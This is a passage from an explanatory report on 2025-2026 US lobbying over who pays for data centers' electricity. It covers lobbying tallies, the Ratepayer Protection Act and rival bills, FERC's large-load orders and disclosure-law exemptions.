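Building a trend from different sources is risky. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The 23% increase implies a total of about $6.1 million for the spring, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added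 outside firms' fees to the companies' own totals, which would count some of the money twice, or it may have included more subsidiaries. Comparing POGO's $7.5 million for the summer with Issue One's $4.4 million for the spring would show a 70% jump in one quarter, about three times the increase POGO found with a consistent method.

### Why none of these totals is spending on data centers

Each total comes from reports that give one sum for everything the client lobbied on. In Shimel's figures, for example, the 50 organizations that named the Ratepayer Protection Act reported about $42.4 million of federal lobbying for April to June 2026, an average of almost $850,000 each. Shimel warns that this is not what they spent on the bill, and that it may include some fees twice. The Data Center Coalition's $480,000, which probably went almost entirely to data center issues, would be about 1% of that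 sum. The 50 organizations' spending on data centers could be almost anywhere between those two amounts.

Total lobbying spending can also stay level while lobbying on data centers multiplies. Suppose a company spends $4 million on lobbying each spring, and the share of its lobbyists' time given to data centers rises from 5% in 2025 to 20% in 2026. Its spending on data center lobbying has risen from $200,000 to $800,000, but its reported total is still $4 million. Such shifts could reconcile Issue One's 8% with a doubling in the number of organizations. Much of the doubling may also have come from organizations with small budgets, such as electric cooperatives, which would hardly affect a total for large technology companies.

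OpenSecrets' industry totals are broader still. Neugarten writes that the "electric manufacturing and equipment sector" spent more than $226 million on lobbying in 2025, partly to support the growth of data centers. Despite its name, the category includes technology companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The total covers everything these and many other companies lobbied on, which for technology companies includes privacy, trade, taxes and online safety. Much of this money is also in the company totals, so adding the two would count it twice.

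Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbying firms' income from AI work at almost $130 million in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, up 38% from a year earlier. Its reporters searched the firms' reports for about 30 terms and added up what clients had paid the firms whose reports contained them.

The sum overcounts data center lobbying in some ways and undercounts it in others. The search terms include "robotics", "self-driving" and "smart glasses", and a matching report counts in full, even if AI was one subject among many. One of the bigger clients was the Recording Industry Association of America, which paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 and wants to protect copyright from AI companies. The terms do not include "data center", so a report that mentions data centers but none of the listed terms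 does not count. The total also leaves out organizations' own reports, so it would include nothing spent by a utility that lobbies only through its own staff.

Some spending never reaches the public record. TurbineOne, a defense company, gets advice on its AI messaging from the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners. The firm is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so neither discloses the fees. Fees for similar advice to a data center developer would also go undisclosed.

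### Where the tallies agree

All these tallies went up, but at very different rates.

| Tally | What it measures | Comparison | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Coalition, from Shimel | Its total federal spending | Spring 2025 to spring 2026 | 284% |
| Tanglis and O'Grady | Lobbyists naming data centers | 2024 to 2025 | 165% |
| Cama | Organizations lobbying on data centers | Spring 2025 to spring 2026 | At least 103% |
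| POGO | Total spending of three AI companies | Summer 2025 to summer 2026 | 61% |
| Bloomberg Government | Lobbying firms' income from AI clients | Late 2024 to late 2025 | 38% |
| Tanglis and O'Grady | Clients naming any AI issue | 2024 to 2025 | 25% |
| Bloomberg Government | Total spending of utilities | 2024 to 2025 (projected) | 14% |
| Issue One | Total spending of large technology companies | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 8% |

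The three tallies confined to data centers grew fastest, followed by those on AI, and the totals for whole industries grew least. This pattern fits a sharp rise in data center lobbying from a low base, with much smaller changes in the rest of these organizations' lobbying. Changes in filers' wording probably account for some of the growth in the two data center head counts. They cannot explain the rise in spending by the Coalition, though it is only one organization.

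Public Citizen's count is the strongest support for POLITICO's because it comes from a different group, uses a different unit and covers a longer period. The two are not fully independent, however, because both are based on searching the same reports for much the same words. A general change in how filers describe their work would have raised both counts.

No one appears to have published a count of data center clients for July to September 2026, so there are only spending figures for those months. The three AI companies in POGO's tally spent more than in the spring, while Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms* describes record revenue at some lobbying firms and declines at others. Neither result shows whether the number of organizations lobbying on data centers kept rising.

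## The bills in Congress and who lobbied on them

Four bills stand out in Cama's account of what organizations lobbied on in the spring of 2026.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340, S. 5028) | Rep. Gabe Evans (R), Rep. Kathy Castor (D), Sen. Jon Husted (R) | Make states consider charging data centers for the power plants and lines they need |
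| GRID Act (S. 3852) | Sen. Josh Hawley (R), Sen. Richard Blumenthal (D) | Make new data centers build their own power supply |
| National moratorium (S. 4214, H.R. 9442) | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I), Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Halt new data centers nationwide |
| Public Oversight of Water and Energy Reporting Act (H.R. 9019) | Rep. Chip Roy (R) | Make data centers disclose more about their operations |

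Only the Ratepayer Protection Act seems to have reached a floor vote. The House passed it in September 2026, but the Senate twice failed to advance it. None of the four bills appears to have become law by early December, and any not enacted will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

Lobbying reports don't show which side a filer took, so readers have to look for that in letters to Congress, press releases and comments to reporters. Some organizations stated no position in any of these. Meta lobbied on the Ratepayer Protection Act but did not respond when Portuondo asked for its view while reporting *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* (2026).

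### What a state would have to do under the Ratepayer Protection Act

Evans and Castor introduced the bill on June 18, 2026. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie, Chairman Latta, and Rep. Evans on the Introduction* (2026) describes it as putting the principles of a voluntary White House pledge into law while "preserving local decision making". Castor's main concern is fairness to customers in Florida who already struggle with their bills. In *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026), she argues that families, farmers and small businesses should not pay for infrastructure that serves the world's wealthiest companies.

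The bill would add a 22nd standard to section 111(d) of the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), which lists standards for electric utilities that Congress wants states to consider. State regulators must hold a public hearing on each standard and then decide in writing whether to adopt it, but they are free to decline.

The committee's July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), has a standard with two main parts. First, the rate a utility charges a large-load customer must recover the full additional cost of any power plant, transmission line or local upgrade needed to serve that customer. The customer still owes this money if it breaks its contract or stops buying power. Second, the utility must obtain payment or a financial guarantee before it builds.

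In the earlier invented example, a utility spent $300 million on an upgrade for one data center, to be paid off over 30 years. If the data center closed after ten years, $200 million would still be unpaid. Under the standard, the data center's owner would owe that amount, and the guarantee would protect the utility if the owner could not pay. A household's yearly share of grid costs would return to the $100 it paid before the data center arrived, instead of rising to about $111.

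A state would have to follow a timetable:

1. Within one year of the bill becoming law, regulators start considering the standard or set a date for a hearing.
2. Within two years, they finish and decide whether to adopt it.
3. They can skip both steps for a utility if, before the bill became law, the state had already adopted a comparable standard for it, regulators had held a proceeding on one, or the legislature had voted on one.

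The exemption applies whatever the outcome of the earlier proceeding or vote, so a state that considered and rejected such a rule in 2025 would not have to consider it again.

The standard also applies only to sites with a peak demand of at least 100 MW, and only to customers that request or sign a contract after the bill becomes law. It covers the cost of upgrades but not increases in the market price of electricity, which a big new customer can push up for everyone. Household bills could therefore still rise in a state that adopted the whole standard. The Steel Manufacturers Association wrote in a letter included in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2026) that wholesale prices in the country's largest regional power market rose 56% in 2025.

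Regulators and utilities in 24 states have already adopted "fair share agreements", under which developers pay for the infrastructure they need, and decisions are pending in six more, according to the Edison Electric Institute (2026). If all of these count as comparable, the bill would raise a new question in only 20 to 26 states. It would also apply to some utilities in the other states, because the exemption is granted to individual utilities. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners judged that the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way, according to *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026).

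### Why the Data Center Coalition turned against the bill

Technology companies responded fairly favorably to the bill in June. Microsoft endorsed it. Google, which says it already protects customers from these costs, backed the bill as a way to make all data center operators do the same. The companies' best argument for regulation is that a firm already paying these costs has little to lose from the rule and gains if its competitors must pay too. Amazon told Portuondo that it supported "the idea" and was committed to paying for the generation and grid upgrades its facilities need. It also wanted faster permits for energy projects. The Data Center Coalition, to which all three belong, said it was still reviewing the details with its members.

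Argus Media's *House committee advances data center power bill* (2026) reports that a subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote on June 24. That version covered any nonresidential customer that needed 100 MW or more, including steel mills as well as data centers.

Before the full committee met on July 20, its leaders released a substitute that covered only data centers (Davidson, 2026, *House committee narrows data center energy bill*). The new definition covers sites that use electricity mainly for data storage and computing, and keeps the 100 MW threshold. The committee approved the bill 52 to 0 the next day (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026, *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*).

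The Coalition then told POLITICO that it had backed the initial version but objected to the new one. Its president, Josh Levi, said the changes "single out the data center industry" and leave households exposed to costs from other growing industries (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*).

The Coalition has a good argument for this. A substation costs the same whether it serves a data center or a steel mill, so if whoever causes a cost should pay it, the customer's line of business is irrelevant. The Steel Manufacturers Association says electric arc furnaces draw 40 to 200 MW per mill, so some new mills would have met the original threshold. Under the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory's projections, about two-thirds of the growth in US electricity use to 2030 will come from sources other than data centers, though much of that will presumably come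 from customers far smaller than 100 MW.

Steelmakers and other heavy users of electricity liked the change for the same reason the Coalition disliked it. The American Iron and Steel Institute and Industrial Energy Consumers of America endorsed it. Kevin Dempsey, the institute's president, said it would let the domestic steel industry keep investing in manufacturing and jobs. Electricity is one of the biggest costs of making steel, and the Steel Manufacturers Association says its members are investing $25 billion in US plants. Steelmakers see data centers as a new competitor for power, and they don't want a rule meant for data centers to raise the cost of a new mill.

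The narrowing may matter less in practice than either side suggests. A state could adopt the standard for data centers and apply the same terms to steel mills, or, if it disliked singling out one industry, reject the standard and write a broader one. But the change makes data centers the only industry that federal law names as a problem for ratepayers, and Davidson noted that it might give companies grounds to sue.

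Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee, told Cama that the companies had done a poor job of explaining to communities what a data center is worth to them, so communities wanted protection. He said he wanted the data centers built, but added, "I don't think there's a scenario where they just do whatever they want." He did not answer the complaint about steel mills. Guthrie was facing protests over data centers in his district.

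The narrowing also left the Coalition with a different position from two of its most important members, Microsoft and Google. Both had endorsed the bill before the change, and as of July 22 neither had publicly changed its position. They may still have supported the bill, or they may have been content to let the Coalition object.

Some free-market groups had other objections. The National Taxpayers Union told the committee to "rethink" the bill in its *Energy and Commerce Committee Should Pass Load Forecasting Bill* (2026). Americans for Prosperity, a conservative activist group, did not name the bill in its April letter to the committee, but it warned against blaming AI for higher costs. It argued that slow permits and outdated regulation stop companies from building enough power supply, and that more supply would lower electricity bills.

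### Utilities that agree on the goal and differ on the method

Utilities of nearly every kind say that data centers should pay for what they need, but their positions differ depending on who owns and regulates the utility.

The Edison Electric Institute represents investor-owned utilities, which serve most US customers and earn a return for shareholders on the lines and plants they build. These utilities argue that a large customer on the right terms is good for everyone. In the White House's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), the institute's chief executive, Drew Maloney, says that connecting data centers responsibly creates "win-wins". In the invented example, households are better off as long as the data center pays for its own upgrade. The institute lobbied on the bill, and its stated aims of supporting responsible data center development and protecting customers from cost shifts are close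 to the bill's. State regulators already approve these utilities' rates, so giving regulators another standard to consider would not change much in how the utilities work.

The American Public Power Association, which represents about 2,000 community-owned utilities serving more than 55 million people, supported the draft bill's goal in an April letter but opposed using section 111(d) to reach it. State commissions do not set most of these utilities' rates, so the utilities themselves would have to consider the standard. The association argued that many had already set terms for data centers or were working on them, and that a federal requirement would at best duplicate this work and at worst slow it down.

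The exemption for earlier proceedings addresses part of that complaint, because a utility that has already considered a comparable standard does not have to start again. But the July text still applied to utilities outside state rate regulation, so the association did not get the change it wanted.

The association also asked that its members be allowed to sign customized contracts of up to 20 years with large customers, a change that could matter more to them. Treasury rules tied to the utilities' tax-exempt debt limit these contracts to three years. If a data center paid $10 million a year toward the $300 million upgrade, a three-year contract would secure $30 million of the cost and a 20-year contract would secure $200 million. If the data center left after the contract ended, a municipal utility would have no shareholders to absorb the rest. The Treasury can amend its rules without an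 act of Congress.

Electric cooperatives belong to their customers and face much the same risk. Jim Matheson, who heads the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, says in the association's *Matheson Applauds President Trump's Focus on Keeping Electricity Reliable and Affordable* that developers must cover all the costs of their projects, including generation, transmission and distribution. His statement is about the White House's plans and is not an endorsement of the bill. It demands more than the bill does, because the bill lets each state or utility say no.

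### How the bill passed the House and stalled in the Senate

House Republicans in close races pressed their leaders to hold a vote on the bill, and many signed on as sponsors in the weeks before it. The House passed the bill 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026. *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026) reports that all three opponents were progressive Democrats. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the committee, voted for the bill but called it "imperfect".

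The next day, Husted, an Ohio Republican who had introduced the Senate version in July, tried to pass the House bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, blocked it and asked the Senate to pass his own bill instead. Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) reports that Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, then blocked Heinrich's bill.

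On September 30 a Senate motion to take up the House bill failed 57–43, three votes short of the 60 needed. Four Democrats voted in favor: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) describes the bill as stalled, with senators about to leave Washington to campaign. There seems to have been no further vote on it by early December.

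The two parties mostly agreed in public that data centers should pay, but they disagreed about whether a bill that would only have states consider the idea was worth passing. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called it "toothless" and said that Democrats wanted to require payment by law. Heinrich's bill would do that by making AI companies and other large customers finance the grid infrastructure they need, in return for reliable transmission service. Because it covers other large customers, it would also address the Data Center Coalition's complaint about scope.

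Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, takes a third approach in the Power for the People Act, which Paul Tonko of New York leads in the House. The bill would set more detailed federal rules on dividing the costs and also deal with pollution, land use and noise.

Husted answered that no other bill could become law. If people believe that each new data center raises their utility bills, he argued, communities will reject projects, construction will slow and China will gain ground. On this view, a modest bill that reassures the public also helps the industry. John Thune, the Republican leader, pointed to the House vote and said that Democrats simply wanted to deny Republicans a win in an election year.

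House Democrats' votes make the Senate Democrats' objection look partly tactical, but the two groups differed in their power to block a bill. The minority party in the House cannot stop a bill the majority wants, so a Democrat there who wanted something stronger gained nothing by voting no. In the Senate, 41 votes are enough to block a bill, which may lead to a better one. Senate Democrats could also have objected both for electoral reasons and because they really preferred a mandate.

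Both sides exaggerated on the floor. Husted said the bill was the only way available that day to lower electricity prices, but it would not lower them until a state adopted the standard, which could take two years, and it would then mainly prevent increases. Democrats called the bill voluntary, but although states could decline to adopt the standard, the hearing would be mandatory. A hearing has some value because it puts evidence on the record and forces regulators to explain a refusal. Consumer Reports welcomed the committee's vote for the bill but noted that adoption would be optional.

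A mandate would also have problems, since states have traditionally set the rates that local customers pay. In an April letter about permits for power lines, the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents state regulators, urged Heinrich and the Senate committee's chairman not to move more authority to the federal government. The letter did not concern electricity rates, but it suggests that state regulators would resist a federal rule on who pays, which they would have to apply.

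### The GRID Act and data centers that power themselves

The GRID Act (Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers) is more drastic and would require new data centers to build their own generating capacity. Senators Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sponsored the bill. In July, Representative Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican running for governor, introduced a similar House bill that would make data centers get both energy and water from independent sources.

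Its advantage is that nobody has to work out which upgrades a data center caused. If the data center in the invented example built its own plant and never connected to the grid, a household would keep paying $100 a year, avoiding any share of an expensive upgrade but losing the chance of a lower bill. If the data center kept a grid connection as a backup, someone would still have to decide who paid for that line.

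More than a dozen lobbying reports named the bill. The utilities' public statements suggest that they oppose it, since they want to serve data centers on terms that protect other customers, and a data center that generates its own power does not need a utility.

Companies that sell on-site generators could gain from the bill. Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity, reported lobbying in late 2025 on "energy delivery challenges" related to data centers, according to Larreal and colleagues. That description doesn't mention a specific bill, so it does not show that the company supports this one.

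In July, Cama wrote that the GRID Act had not gained much traction, and Davidson called the Ratepayer Protection Act the only major data center energy bill to gain any.

### The national moratorium

In late 2025, Sanders, an independent from Vermont, called for a pause on all data center construction. He later introduced the Senate bill for a national moratorium, and Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, leads the House version. Sanders gave rising electricity bills as one of the main reasons, but he also told Larreal and colleagues that the country was unprepared for the changes AI would bring. Requiring data centers to pay for their own power would address only the first concern.

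Food & Water Watch has worked closely with both sponsors. Jim Walsh, its policy director, said of the Ratepayer Protection Act, "This is not it." He argued that Congress needs a comprehensive framework to protect communities and that the first step is to stop other projects from going ahead. A data center and the lines that serve it will be there for decades, so rules passed after construction come too late for the people who live nearby.

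Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, describes conservative ranchers and farmers joining left-leaning environmentalists in their concern over water, pollution and the loss of farmland. In New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex, the Center for Biological Diversity has challenged the state's approval of wells to supply it, saying the state ignored its own rules on notifying the public. Making the developers pay for electricity would not settle that dispute, which is about water and public notice.

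Pallone has endorsed a national moratorium but treats it more as a fallback, saying in July that one might be needed if Congress failed to put sufficient safeguards in place. Walsh wants the halt first and the rules afterward. That difference helps explain how Pallone could back both a moratorium and a bill that Food & Water Watch dismissed.

Building trades unions have perhaps the most direct stake in data center construction. Their members work on a huge number of the projects, and Levy reports that union locals are rushing to recruit apprentices and expand training centers. National leaders say membership is growing faster than they have ever seen. The unions advocate for data centers in Congress and statehouses, and their members often answer residents' complaints at town meetings in ways that technology executives rarely do. Their best argument is that these are skilled jobs available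 now, and that a moratorium would stop both the work and the training.

Contractors that employ union electricians also have a lot at stake. The National Electrical Contractors Association, which has 4,500 of these firms as members, told the House committee in April that its contractors were building data centers across the country at an accelerating pace.

Labor is divided on data centers, however. The American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, with 1.4 million members, wrote to the same committee that tax breaks for data centers drain the budgets that pay for public services and its members' jobs. It cited research by the watchdog group Good Jobs First, which found that at least ten states lose more than $100 million a year to these tax breaks. The union wanted technology companies to bear the full cost of data centers and households to see no rate increase, which goes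 further than the Ratepayer Protection Act, but its letter did not ask for a moratorium. The two unions can reasonably disagree about the same project, because electricians are paid to build it and city employees depend on the taxes it pays afterward.

The moratorium was unlikely to pass this Congress. New York has halted large projects within the state, but Cama found that neither party's leaders in Congress had endorsed a national halt. Davidson described the idea as still unpopular with many Democrats.

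### Disclosure of water and energy use

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has not supported a national moratorium. Patrick Drupp, its director of climate policy, told Cama that its lobbying on data centers was mostly about transparency. He said the public knows little about how much electricity and water data centers use, how they run their backup power, or how much noise they make. The club has also supported some Democratic bills, including proposals to set emissions standards for data centers.

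H.R. 9019, from Rep. Roy, a Texas Republican, would create a range of new disclosure requirements for data centers. The case for starting with disclosure is that every other proposal depends on facts that are hard to get. Regulators need a good estimate of how much power a data center will draw before they can charge it for the upgrades it makes necessary, and a town needs to know how much water a project will use to judge the risk to its wells. People who disagree about whether to build data centers can still agree to measure their power and water use, and Cama describes the idea as having support in both parties.

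Disclosure alone would not protect anyone, and Food & Water Watch would likely raise this objection. If a data center raises a household's bill, knowing exactly how much power the center used does not help the household. Information gathered during construction may also come too late to change a project.

The House had other measures with a similar aim. Its science committee scheduled a June vote on H.R. 9372, which is meant to improve how researchers and officials analyze data centers' energy and water use. Members writing the 2027 energy budget added an amendment on data center energy use. The annual survey that the Energy Information Administration proposed in November may provide some of the information even if none of these measures becomes law.

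## Lobbying of regulators and the White House, and election spending

While Congress debated bills that have not become law, federal regulators were working on some of the same questions under their existing powers. Cama found that more than 20 organizations reported lobbying on executive branch action in the spring of 2026. Nearly 175 companies, agencies and groups filed written comments on one such action, a FERC proceeding on large electricity users that began in October 2025. The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not treat such comments as lobbying, so a search of lobbying reports can miss organizations that only filed comments.

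### The Energy Secretary's proposal

Energy Secretary Chris Wright started the proceeding on October 23, 2025, by asking FERC to consider federal rules for connecting large loads. These are customers, such as big data centers, that draw enough electricity to affect how utilities plan and pay for the grid. FERC is an independent commission, but the secretary can legally propose a rule and set a reasonable deadline for final action. Wright's letter, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025), gave FERC until April 30, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *US Energy Regulator to Soon Make Data Center Connection Decision* (2026) calls the request highly unusual and reports that lawmakers questioned what it meant for the commission's independence.

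The proposal contained 14 principles for customers that need more than about 20 MW. Some concern the studies engineers do before a large customer connects, which model how its demand will affect nearby lines and identify the upgrades the grid needs. FERC asked for views on whether customers that agree to cut their use when power is short should get faster studies, perhaps within 60 days. It also asked how to protect reliability when an existing power plant would switch some or all of its output from the grid to a new data center beside it.

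Large customers would also pay 100% of the cost of the network upgrades they need, according to Hogan Lovells' *The DOE proposes a standardized FERC interconnection process for large industrial load*. The proposal left open whether they would get the money back as credits, as power plant developers can. Full credits would largely defeat the purpose. If a data center paid $300 million for an upgrade and recovered all of it through lower transmission bills, it would in effect have lent the money, and other customers would end up sharing the cost.

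### Federal or state authority

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power sales and leaves retail sales to the states. A large data center is usually a retail customer, but it may connect directly to an interstate line, so both levels of government can claim authority over the connection. Wright acknowledged in his letter that FERC had not historically regulated such connections but argued that they fall "squarely" within its jurisdiction. According to the National Law Review's summary, the department argues that large connections are a critical part of fair access to transmission and directly affect wholesale rates. The states would still regulate retail sales and decide where data centers could go.

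State regulators disagreed. Utility Dive reports that their association, NARUC, told FERC that the Act puts retail connections of any size under state authority. In rate cases, state commissions divide a utility's costs among homes, businesses and industry. NARUC also argued that states would lose some control over this division if FERC set the terms for one small class of retail customers. Energy Central's *NARUC urges FERC to pump the brakes on data center regulation* reports that the association proposed a conference in January 2026 instead of a quick rule.

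PJM Interconnection, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, warned that if FERC made grid operators manage waiting lists for large loads, the dispute over authority could go to court. This is a serious objection to a plan meant to save time, because developers could wait years to learn which rules applied. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, feared that standard procedures would override work the states had already done, and suggested that FERC issue a policy statement to guide the industry. By then, states had approved or were considering more than 60 sets of rates and terms for large loads.

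### What companies and consumer advocates wanted

Data center companies had more reason to welcome a federal process, because a company building in ten states may face ten different procedures. The Data Center Coalition told FERC that this patchwork creates uncertainty and delays investment. It supported a uniform approach if existing agreements stayed in force and projects at an advanced stage did not need new studies. It also wanted the rules to support stand-alone data centers that buy power from the market.

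Microsoft favored standard study requirements partly because they would deter speculation, according to NASUCA (2025), which represents state consumer advocates. A developer that applies in several places for one data center makes future demand look larger than it is and adds to everyone's wait. Amazon's energy business also supported a clear federal process. Technology companies asked FERC to encourage them to build data centers at power plants, according to *Big tech, states and utilities weigh in on DOE data center plan* (Camacho, 2025). Meta, however, joined public power utilities in urging caution about a single national rule.

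The Edison Electric Institute, the association of investor-owned utilities, objected to the payment principle. It wanted large customers to pay for their use of the transmission system instead of paying directly for upgrades, and it wanted utilities to earn a return on the whole network, including those upgrades. If a utility invests $300 million in an upgrade and regulators allow it a return of, say, 8%, it earns $24 million in the first year, whereas it earns no return on an upgrade that the data center pays for.

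Charging for use can protect households, but only if the charge is high enough. In the earlier invented example, a charge based on electricity bought recovered only a tenth of the cost of the data center's upgrade. The Institute's statement that data centers should not shift costs to other customers does not settle whether the charge would be high enough.

Consumer advocates feared that large customers would bypass local utilities. NASUCA argued that the proposal would let power plants serve data centers directly, even in states where a utility has the exclusive right to serve its territory. In the invented example, a household saves $10 a year because the data center helps pay for the old grid. The household would lose that saving if the data center could avoid the local utility's charges. NASUCA also called the April deadline "patently unreasonable" for such a large change. OPSI (2025),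 which represents state regulators in PJM's region, wanted the division of costs to stay visible so that those who caused the costs would pay them.

The Electric Power Supply Association, which represents independent power producers, argued that new customers must get the same treatment as existing ones, even when generating capacity is short. Under that principle, a regulator could not make a new data center wait or pay more because the region lacked power plants.

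### FERC's orders of June 2026

FERC missed Wright's deadline and did not issue a rule. On June 18, 2026, it ordered each of the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify its terms for connecting large loads or propose better ones. The orders use section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which allows FERC to change terms it finds unjust or unreasonable. FERC left the rulemaking open for possible use in regions without such an operator. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* gives the fullest account of the orders.

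The commission declined to claim new authority over the connections themselves. It relied on its existing power over transmission service and said the cost of upgrades affects the rates it already regulates. The table compares the outcome with some of the requests.

| Request | Who made it | What FERC did |
|---|---|---|
| A final rule by April 30 | Wright | Issued no rule, but six orders in June |
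| No federal authority over retail connections | NARUC | Claimed no new authority over connections |
| A more uniform national process | Data Center Coalition | Set common goals but let each region write its own terms |
| Room for regional processes | MISO | Agreed |
| Protection for existing agreements | Data Center Coalition and Edison Electric Institute | Said the orders should not disrupt them |
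| Payment for use of the grid, not for upgrades | Edison Electric Institute | Called for a guaranteed minimum payment and asked for views on its size |

The orders define a large load as a customer that needs at least 50 MW and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. Wright's proposal set the threshold at 20 MW and the Ratepayer Protection Act set it at 100 MW, so a 60 MW data center would fall under FERC's orders but not under the bill. FERC wants studies to take no more than 60 to 90 days. Applicants would have to disclose similar requests made elsewhere and meet stricter conditions as a study went on. These requirements should remove some speculative projects.

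The guaranteed payment addresses data centers that are planned but never built. Suppose two utilities share the cost of a region's transmission lines, and one asks for a $300 million upgrade for a data center that the developer later cancels. The other utility's customers could end up paying part of the bill. Under the orders, the utility that asked for the upgrade would owe a minimum payment and could rely on a guarantee from the developer to cover it. If the guarantee fell short, the state, not FERC, would decide whether that utility's households made up the difference. FERC says in its summary that preventing cost shifts among retail customers is up to the states.

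FERC also objected to the way some large customers subtract their own generation from their demand. A data center that uses 100 MW and has an 80 MW plant on site might pay transmission charges on only 20 MW, although it could need all 100 MW from the grid if its plant failed. The orders would limit this practice and create services for data centers willing to reduce their use, including a temporary one for those waiting for upgrades.

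Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC did not go as far as the administration wanted but put grid operators on a "short leash". The Department of Energy (2026) still welcomed the decision. Mark Christie, a Republican former chairman of FERC, also welcomed it, though he called the department's proposal "very flawed" in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*.

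The dispute over authority may return. Commissioner Judy Chang invited states to say whether the orders still went too far, and Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would use more of its power if states moved too slowly. White & Case also sees a legal weakness, because FERC took most of its evidence from a national rulemaking and used it to question the terms of particular regions.

Grid operators had 60 days to answer and could ask for up to 90 more. The major ones filed proposals on November 16. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM proposed studying large loads and new power plants in a single one-year review. That is much longer than FERC's 60 to 90 days, although PJM's review would also cover power plants. Other proposals dealt with flexible demand, customers that bring their own generating capacity,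 and clearer cost information. The 30-day public comment period runs until mid-December, so as of early December FERC had set the direction of the reforms but not the final terms.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge goes further than FERC's orders. Companies that sign it promise to pay for all the grid and power plant upgrades their data centers need. Hundreds had signed by late July 2026, when Trump held an event in Washington for new signers and called the industry "an amazing group".

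The pledge is nonbinding, so ratepayers could not use it to force a signer to pay for a substation. Any legal duty to pay comes from the company's contract with the utility or from rates that regulators have approved. The pledge could still have some effect, because a company that breaks a public commitment to the president risks embarrassment, and state regulators can cite the commitment when negotiating terms.

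The number of signers does not show whether they comply. Testing that would mean comparing the cost of each project's upgrades with what the company paid, which outsiders would often struggle to do. *Amidst Boom, Data Center Lobby Expands Its Influence, Spending, and Tactics* (Hendrix, 2025) describes widespread nondisclosure agreements between developers and local governments, and the Data Center Coalition has argued that publishing a data center's energy use could reveal trade secrets. A company could also keep the promise and still raise household bills by pushing up the market price of power.

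### What the disclosure law exempts

Organizations that lobbied the White House on the pledge would normally have to report it if they met the Act's thresholds. The Act exempts several other kinds of communication from its definition of a lobbying contact:

- written comments in a public proceeding, and anything else a person says on the record there;
- responses to a Federal Register notice that asks for public comment, if they go to the official named in the notice;
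- testimony to a congressional committee;
- written answers to an official's request for specific information;
- speeches, articles and other material for the public.

Preparation counts as lobbying only when it is meant for a lobbying contact, so a company could pay lawyers and engineers for months of work on a FERC filing without reporting any of the cost.

The exempt comments are still public. A comment in FERC's docket usually reveals much more than a lobbying report, because it gives the organization's position and its reasons. The exemption matters mainly to people who use a count of lobbying reports to measure all efforts to influence the government.

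In 2025 the Data Center Coalition sent the White House science office a public comment on plans for AI policy. It asked for faster permits, limits on court review of permits, and a nationwide permit for data centers under the Clean Water Act. Josh Levi, its president, told Hendrix that the Coalition had also consulted the office directly. Direct talks with White House staff about policy generally count as lobbying contacts, but the public comment was exempt.

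Private talks with FERC's commissioners also count as lobbying under the Act. FERC's rules forbid outsiders from discussing the merits of a contested case with commissioners off the record, but the ban does not apply to ordinary rulemakings. When FERC moved from a rulemaking to six separate cases, it probably pushed more of the argument into public filings, which the Act does not require anyone to report.

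### PJM's member process

PJM has an unusually large role in data center policy. It expects as much as 70% of future US data centers to locate in its region and projects 30 gigawatts of new demand by 2030, according to FERC's June order. Because PJM is not a government agency, its staff and board are not covered officials under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, and companies can press it to change its rules without reporting this as lobbying.

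PJM's members and other interested parties can influence a proposal before FERC receives it. On urgent questions, they discuss competing plans through a PJM procedure called the Critical Issue Fast Path. PJM (2026) told FERC in July that it was using this procedure to decide how to obtain more generating capacity and how to serve large loads when capacity is short. After the discussions, PJM's board can direct its staff to file a proposal, and FERC decides whether to accept it.

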